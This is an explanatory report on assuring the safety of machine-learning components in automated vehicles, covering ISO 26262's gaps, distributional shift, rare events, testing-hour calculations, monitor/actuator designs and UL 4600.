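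### What engineers in Sweden reported

Borg and colleagues held six workshops in a project involving RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo and two engineering firms. The participants discussed a camera-based detector for animals on the road. Besides the question about hardware failures, they could not settle whether ISO 26262 should treat a neural network as a unit or a larger component, what would count as sufficient test coverage, or which accuracy measures belong in the network's requirements.

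In July and August 2017 the team also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, including 20 in automotive and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations regarded verification and validation of ML as particularly difficult, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Twenty-nine respondents expected ML in safety-critical applications to be important to their organisations.

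Formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods were the most common remedies proposed in the 64 papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed, but the practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them rated extremely promising. People who knew more about ML tended to rate transparency as a more important challenge, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would be perfect agreement). Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find the problem hard to grasp.

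The team recruited a small sample through its own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none of the respondents considered themselves ML experts. The survey is reasonable evidence that many safety engineers felt unprepared in 2017, but it cannot show how prepared carmakers are now.

### When the unit disappears

In their 2017 count, Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers design the architecture and use ML only inside separate units. An end-to-end system has no such units. Their example is a network that Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016 to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, with no separate lane detector or path planner.

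Salay and colleagues argue against treating a group of neurons that responds to lane markings as a lane detector for assessment, because nobody designed the group and it may not last. Training on a slightly different data set can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily. Engineers choose the network's layers, but these are a general framework for computation, and training supplies the actual function.

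An end-to-end design is a problem for Part 6, which relies on a stable division into components. That division lets people understand a complex system one part at a time and lets formal tools combine proofs about the parts. Of the 75 techniques in the 2017 count, 41 apply above the unit level, and an end-to-end design would put many of those in doubt too. Salay and colleagues also cite work showing that, in some cases, such a design needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture.

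A car with separate components can have the same problem if one of them does nearly everything. Part 6 limits the size of components and asks that each have a coherent purpose, but a component's complexity is hard to judge when nobody can read it. Salay and colleagues first recommend that ISO not encourage end-to-end ML, then go further in their conclusion and recommend allowing ML only at the component level.

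Not all carmakers have followed that advice. In 2024, Tesla moved its city-street driving software, a driver assistance system that a person must supervise, to a single end-to-end network. Borg and colleagues had observed in 2018 that the safety arguments for automated features already on sale all relied on a human who could take over. Such an argument makes an opaque network easier to defend because the driver is supposed to catch its errors, but it becomes much weaker if the driver stops watching.

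Large language models raise a similar difficulty because one model may perform many tasks, and no separate part of it corresponds to any one task. ISO/PAS 8800's methods for these models are still incomplete.

### The third edition

Borg and colleagues thought closing the gap would probably take new standards, because incremental updates to ISO 26262 would not be enough. Alongside ISO/PAS 8800, ISO plans a series on AI safety whose later parts can set requirements for specific methods such as ML. It is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262.

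The 2018 edition of Part 6 still applies, though ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists it as confirmed in 2024 and due for revision. *Road vehicles*, the entry for the revision from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 21 October 2024 and lists Part 6 as a working draft.

Other parts have reached the next stage. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, twelve-week ballots opened on 14 October 2026 on the drafts of Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (general guidance). The ballots run into January 2027, so publication could still happen that year, as UL forecast.

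UL also expected the new Part 6 to have a longer annex on configuring ML and guidelines for handling training data. That would answer some of the 2017 criticism directly. But UL published its forecast in January 2024, more than nine months before the revision of Part 6 began, so it describes early plans rather than a draft.

The draft of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance from its scope, as the current Part 6 does. If the new Part 6 keeps that exclusion, ISO 26262 will still not cover a detector that misses people while running exactly as trained.

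## Distributional shift, rare events and the limits of testing

A detector's error rate can also rise without anyone changing the detector, because it depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in good light and 1 in 50 in rain at dusk. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in rain at dusk, it misses about 1.4 per 1,000 overall. In a city where the share is 20%, the same detector misses 4.8 per 1,000. Distributional shift is this kind of difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and the inputs it receives in use.

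### Unrepresentative data, drift and rare events

Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that nothing guarantees a training set is representative of what the car will meet. Even a representative set may contain too few dangerous situations, because those are rare on the road. Salay and Czarnecki add that data can be unrepresentative from the start if the camera points in a slightly different direction on the production car than on the car that collected the images.

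Other data sets are accurate at first but go out of date. Salay and Czarnecki's example is a cityscape that changes slowly until the trained model is no longer valid. Rental scooters, for instance, might become common after the team has collected its images. To address this, their 2018 report adds a requirement, MLTR1, that the team analyse whether its training procedure is adequate. The analysis must cover differences between the training and operating environments, the handling of distributional shift, the weight training gives to safety, and protection against overfitting (learning details peculiar to the training set). Another requirement, MLDS3, is that the team quantify the uncertainty in its data.

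MLTR1 doesn't define how much shift is too much. The team does the analysis during development, before most of the drift has happened, so someone also has to watch for drift once the cars are in use. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) covers detecting anomalies, near misses and departures from the intended operating conditions, and treats design as never finished.

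Rare events are a problem even if the data is representative and nothing drifts. If a situation arises once in 10 million hours of driving, a team that tests for a million hours has about a 90% chance of never meeting it, but a million cars each driving an hour a day will meet it about every ten days.

Koopman and Wagner say a learning algorithm can generalise wrongly from its examples, like a person who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. In their other example, the training data lacks people in wheelchairs, so the detector may not recognise them as pedestrians. Testing won't expose the gap if the test images come from the same source. An engineer who thinks of wheelchair users can add images of them to the data, but can't do this for cases nobody has anticipated, such as the black swan.

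Salay and Czarnecki call an unseen example a "known unknown" if it is similar enough to known examples that its label can be derived from theirs, such as a familiar street with snow added. All other unseen examples are "unknown unknowns". To find some of these, they suggest simulating rare events, or running two different autopilots in one car and recording where the two disagree. They also suggest arguing that nearly all safety-relevant cases are known or close to known ones. This argument is hard to support with data, because a sample contains little information about the cases it lacks. They further suggest adding a novelty detector that triggers an emergency fallback when the car meets something unfamiliar.

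### The billion-hour calculation

Koopman and Wagner calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a very low failure rate. They imagined a fleet of a million cars, each driven for one hour a day, for a total of 10⁶ hours a day. If the fleet may have one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days, the target is one failure per 10⁹ hours, which is about what aviation authorities expect of airliner systems.

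A billion hours of testing without a failure would not be enough to support that target. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the team needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

T ≥ ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

The imagined fleet would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to do that much driving. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

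The formula assumes that test conditions match those in use, that the failure rate stays constant, that failures are independent, and that the software does not change. Distributional shift breaks the first two assumptions. It can also break the assumption of independence, since the first snow of the year could expose the same weakness in thousands of cars on one morning.

The robotaxi company Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. At an average of 20 to 30 miles an hour, that is between 9 and 13.5 million hours, or less than half a percent of 3 × 10⁹ hours. But if one catastrophic failure every ten days were acceptable for the imagined fleet, 30 million hours would be enough, and Waymo would already have driven about a third of that or more.

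The record is already strong evidence for common crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's own analysis of the 270 million miles finds 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

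Those results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the fleet travels only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's 270 million miles come from five metropolitan areas, and in July 2026 the company was preparing driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa and testing its system on a new car model. The new cities and the new car model change the system's inputs, and an assessor cannot tell from the total mileage how much of the old record still applies.

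### What the driving record has to contain

A long record can also mislead if it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned action. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe action (a false alarm) or by allowing an unsafe one (a miss). They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most sceptical conclusion consistent with them.

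Their assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in 10 billion, and wants to be 95% confident in a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference how detailed the record is. Now suppose it fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions:

- If the record shows only that a failure happened, the assessor regains 95% confidence after roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions.
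- If it shows which kind of failure happened, and the assessor has evidence that neither kind can be rarer than some tiny minimum rate, regaining confidence takes about 10¹³ decisions.
- If it shows the kind but the assessor has no such evidence, no number of further successes is enough.

An assessor with the detailed record needs more evidence because a monitor with a very low total failure rate might almost never make one particular kind of error. Seeing that error is then strong evidence against such a low rate. An assessor with the coarse record cannot draw that conclusion and is too optimistic, even when trying to be careful. At ten decisions a second, 10¹³ decisions would take about 280 million hours.

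Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that successive decisions are independent. As the failure-free record grows, the sceptical assessor's confidence then rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions. This is a worst-case result, and the decline comes later when the assessor has less doubt about independence. It still undermines the idea that a fleet can prove its safety simply by driving further.

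### Revalidation after retraining

Retraining a model on newer data to address drift weakens the evidence the team has already gathered. Koopman and Wagner argue that any change to the training set calls for full revalidation. When a programmer edits one function, reviewers can trace which other parts of the program depend on it and retest those. But retraining may alter every weight in a network, and people cannot interpret the weights. A team that adds images of wheelchair users therefore cannot show by inspection that the detector still treats cyclists as before.

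The instability that Salay and colleagues warned about arises because powerful models are usually trained by improving the weights in small steps until they reach a local optimum, of which there can be many. Models at different optima can differ greatly in structure yet behave similarly, so tests of the old model still provide some evidence about a retrained one. But two detectors that agree on almost every image can still differ on a one-in-a-billion image that matters for safety.

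If every version needed 3 × 10⁹ hours of its own, nobody could release an update, so developers need some way to carry evidence over from the old version. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between major software updates or changes of environment, but they point to extensions that use evidence from before a change. Some of these start from an argument that the new version is an improvement. For a neural network, that argument has to rest mostly on tests, which are weakest on rare events. Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few cars and adds more as the record of safe driving grows, which limits the number of people at risk while there is still little evidence.

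### A simple monitor for a complex component

Koopman and Wagner's main remedy is to avoid having to prove that the learned component is safe. They use a monitor/actuator pair, which works as follows:

1. A complex component, the actuator, plans what the car does. It may use ML, and the team develops it to a low ASIL.
2. The team defines a safety envelope, a set of states or actions that it has established are safe.
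3. A separate, simpler monitor, developed to a high ASIL, checks the actuator's behaviour against the envelope.
4. If the behaviour leaves the envelope, the monitor shuts the actuator down.

For example, the envelope might require enough clear road to stop. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 43 metres. The monitor can compute this distance with a short formula and does not have to detect whether the object ahead is a person.

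The pair also makes testing easier. Suppose the actuator issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophic failures to one per 10⁹ hours, the monitor can miss only one such command in a million. The team can support that figure with 95% confidence if the monitor catches every one of about 3 million staged dangerous commands, many of them in simulation, instead of driving for 3 billion hours.

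Salay and Czarnecki include the safety envelope among several designs that protect a car from errors by an ML component.

| Design | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety envelope | A programmed component enforces a stricter safety requirement, and the ML component chooses freely within it | A stricter requirement that can be specified completely |
| Simplex architecture | A cautious fallback replaces the ML component's answer when confidence is low | A trustworthy measure of confidence |
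| Runtime verification | A monitor checks outputs against the partial specification and moves the car to a safe state after a violation | A partial specification |
| Gated architecture | A programmed version of the partial specification answers where it can, and the ML component handles the rest | A partial specification with no exceptions |
| Ensemble | Several different models vote | Models that make different mistakes |

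In Salay and Czarnecki's example of the simplex architecture, the fallback treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the detector's confidence is low. This would be far too cautious as a general rule, but it may be acceptable for a few doubtful cases. The design fails if the detector is wrong with high confidence. Salay and Czarnecki note that one common measure of confidence, the distance from a classifier's decision boundary, becomes less reliable for rarer inputs. A fallback that relies on it may therefore stay inactive in the situations that the training data lacked.

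The gated architecture has a related weakness. A height limit of 8 feet would reject a person on horseback before the ML component could recognise them. Runtime verification would be safer here, because the disagreement between the height limit and the ML component would at least trigger a response.

### What the monitor needs to work

To check that the road is clear, a monitor must locate obstacles, so it needs its own perception. Lidar and radar can detect obstacles without classifying them, but lidar can register spray from a lorry as a solid object, and a monitor that brakes for everything it detects will also brake for harmless objects such as drinks cans.

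Czarnecki and Salay took up this difficulty in later work on perceptual uncertainty, starting with *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2018). They listed sources of uncertainty ranging from the definition of a category, through sensors and labels, to changes in operating conditions. In a 2020 paper, they and several colleagues combined uncertain perception with formal rules for safe distances. If the car cannot distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, it should choose an action that is safe in either case. This is better than trusting a single guess, but the estimate of what the object might be also comes from data and can be wrong when the car meets something new.

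The monitor's record is also hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct, usually by simulation, what the car would have done if the monitor had not braked.

The reduction in testing also depends on the monitor and the actuator failing independently. In the example above, suppose that one dangerous command in 10,000 occurs in fog so thick that neither component can detect the obstacle. The combined failure rate is then at least one per 10⁷ hours, a hundred times the target, however well the monitor performs in clear weather. Where both components use ML, choosing different types of model would do little to protect wheelchair users if both models were trained on images that included none.

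Shutting down is not a safe response for a moving car. A driver assistance system can hand control back to an attentive driver, but a driverless car has to keep steering until it can stop somewhere suitable. Koopman and Wagner reply that the backup can be much simpler than the main system because it needs to work only for a short failover mission, such as pulling over. If the main system fails once in 1,000 hours, the backup fails once in 10,000 hours of use, and pulling over takes 30 seconds, the chance that the backup fails during one mission is about 8 in 10 million. Both systems would then fail together about 0.8 times per 10⁹ hours, so even a rather ordinary backup would meet the target.

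The weak point in this calculation is again the assumption that the two systems fail independently. The backup is most likely to start when something unusual has caused the main system to fail, and its average failure rate may not predict how well it will work then. Stopping on a motorway can also be dangerous in itself. Later work nevertheless still uses the basic design. Salako and Muhammad use a version in which a checker can approve the main system's plan, reject it or switch to a fallback, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes supervisory layers that take over when the main system fails.

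### UL 4600 and Koopman's later views

Koopman later helped write UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case instead of prescribing a fixed set of methods. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). That edition was still the most recent in June 2026.

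A safety case lets a team combine evidence that would be too weak alone, such as simulation results, the design of the monitor and the driving record. UL 4600 also contains long lists of prompts about hazards and unusual conditions the team should consider. These can help a team that has forgotten wheelchair users, for example, but they cannot include hazards that their writers did not imagine.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen explain that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, and that the safety case sets out what is acceptable. A company could therefore write a well-argued safety case for a target that is too lax. Koopman and Widen also note that UL 4600 concentrates on the vehicle's overall risk and highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

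Koopman has since argued that a low total risk is not enough. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he proposes treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet together, instead of a risk to be minimised. A fleet might injure far fewer people than human drivers do and yet hit wheelchair users more often. Its total risk would be low, but it would violate a constraint against putting one group at greater risk. In other slides, Koopman (2025) criticises the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which he takes to mean only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

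He also questions the usual definition of a safety case, which covers a system in a given operating environment. Real environments change and nobody can define them completely, so he wants the safety case to establish who or what will deal with departures from the specified environment. This makes distributional shift part of the safety argument from the beginning. In June 2026 Koopman spoke at an industry conference about machine learning in physical systems, and James (2026) reported the talk under the headline *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*. Koopman and Wagner had reached the same conclusion about testing ten years earlier, but they judged a fleet by one failure rate in their calculation, and Koopman now thinks that no single rate can establish that a vehicle is acceptably safe.
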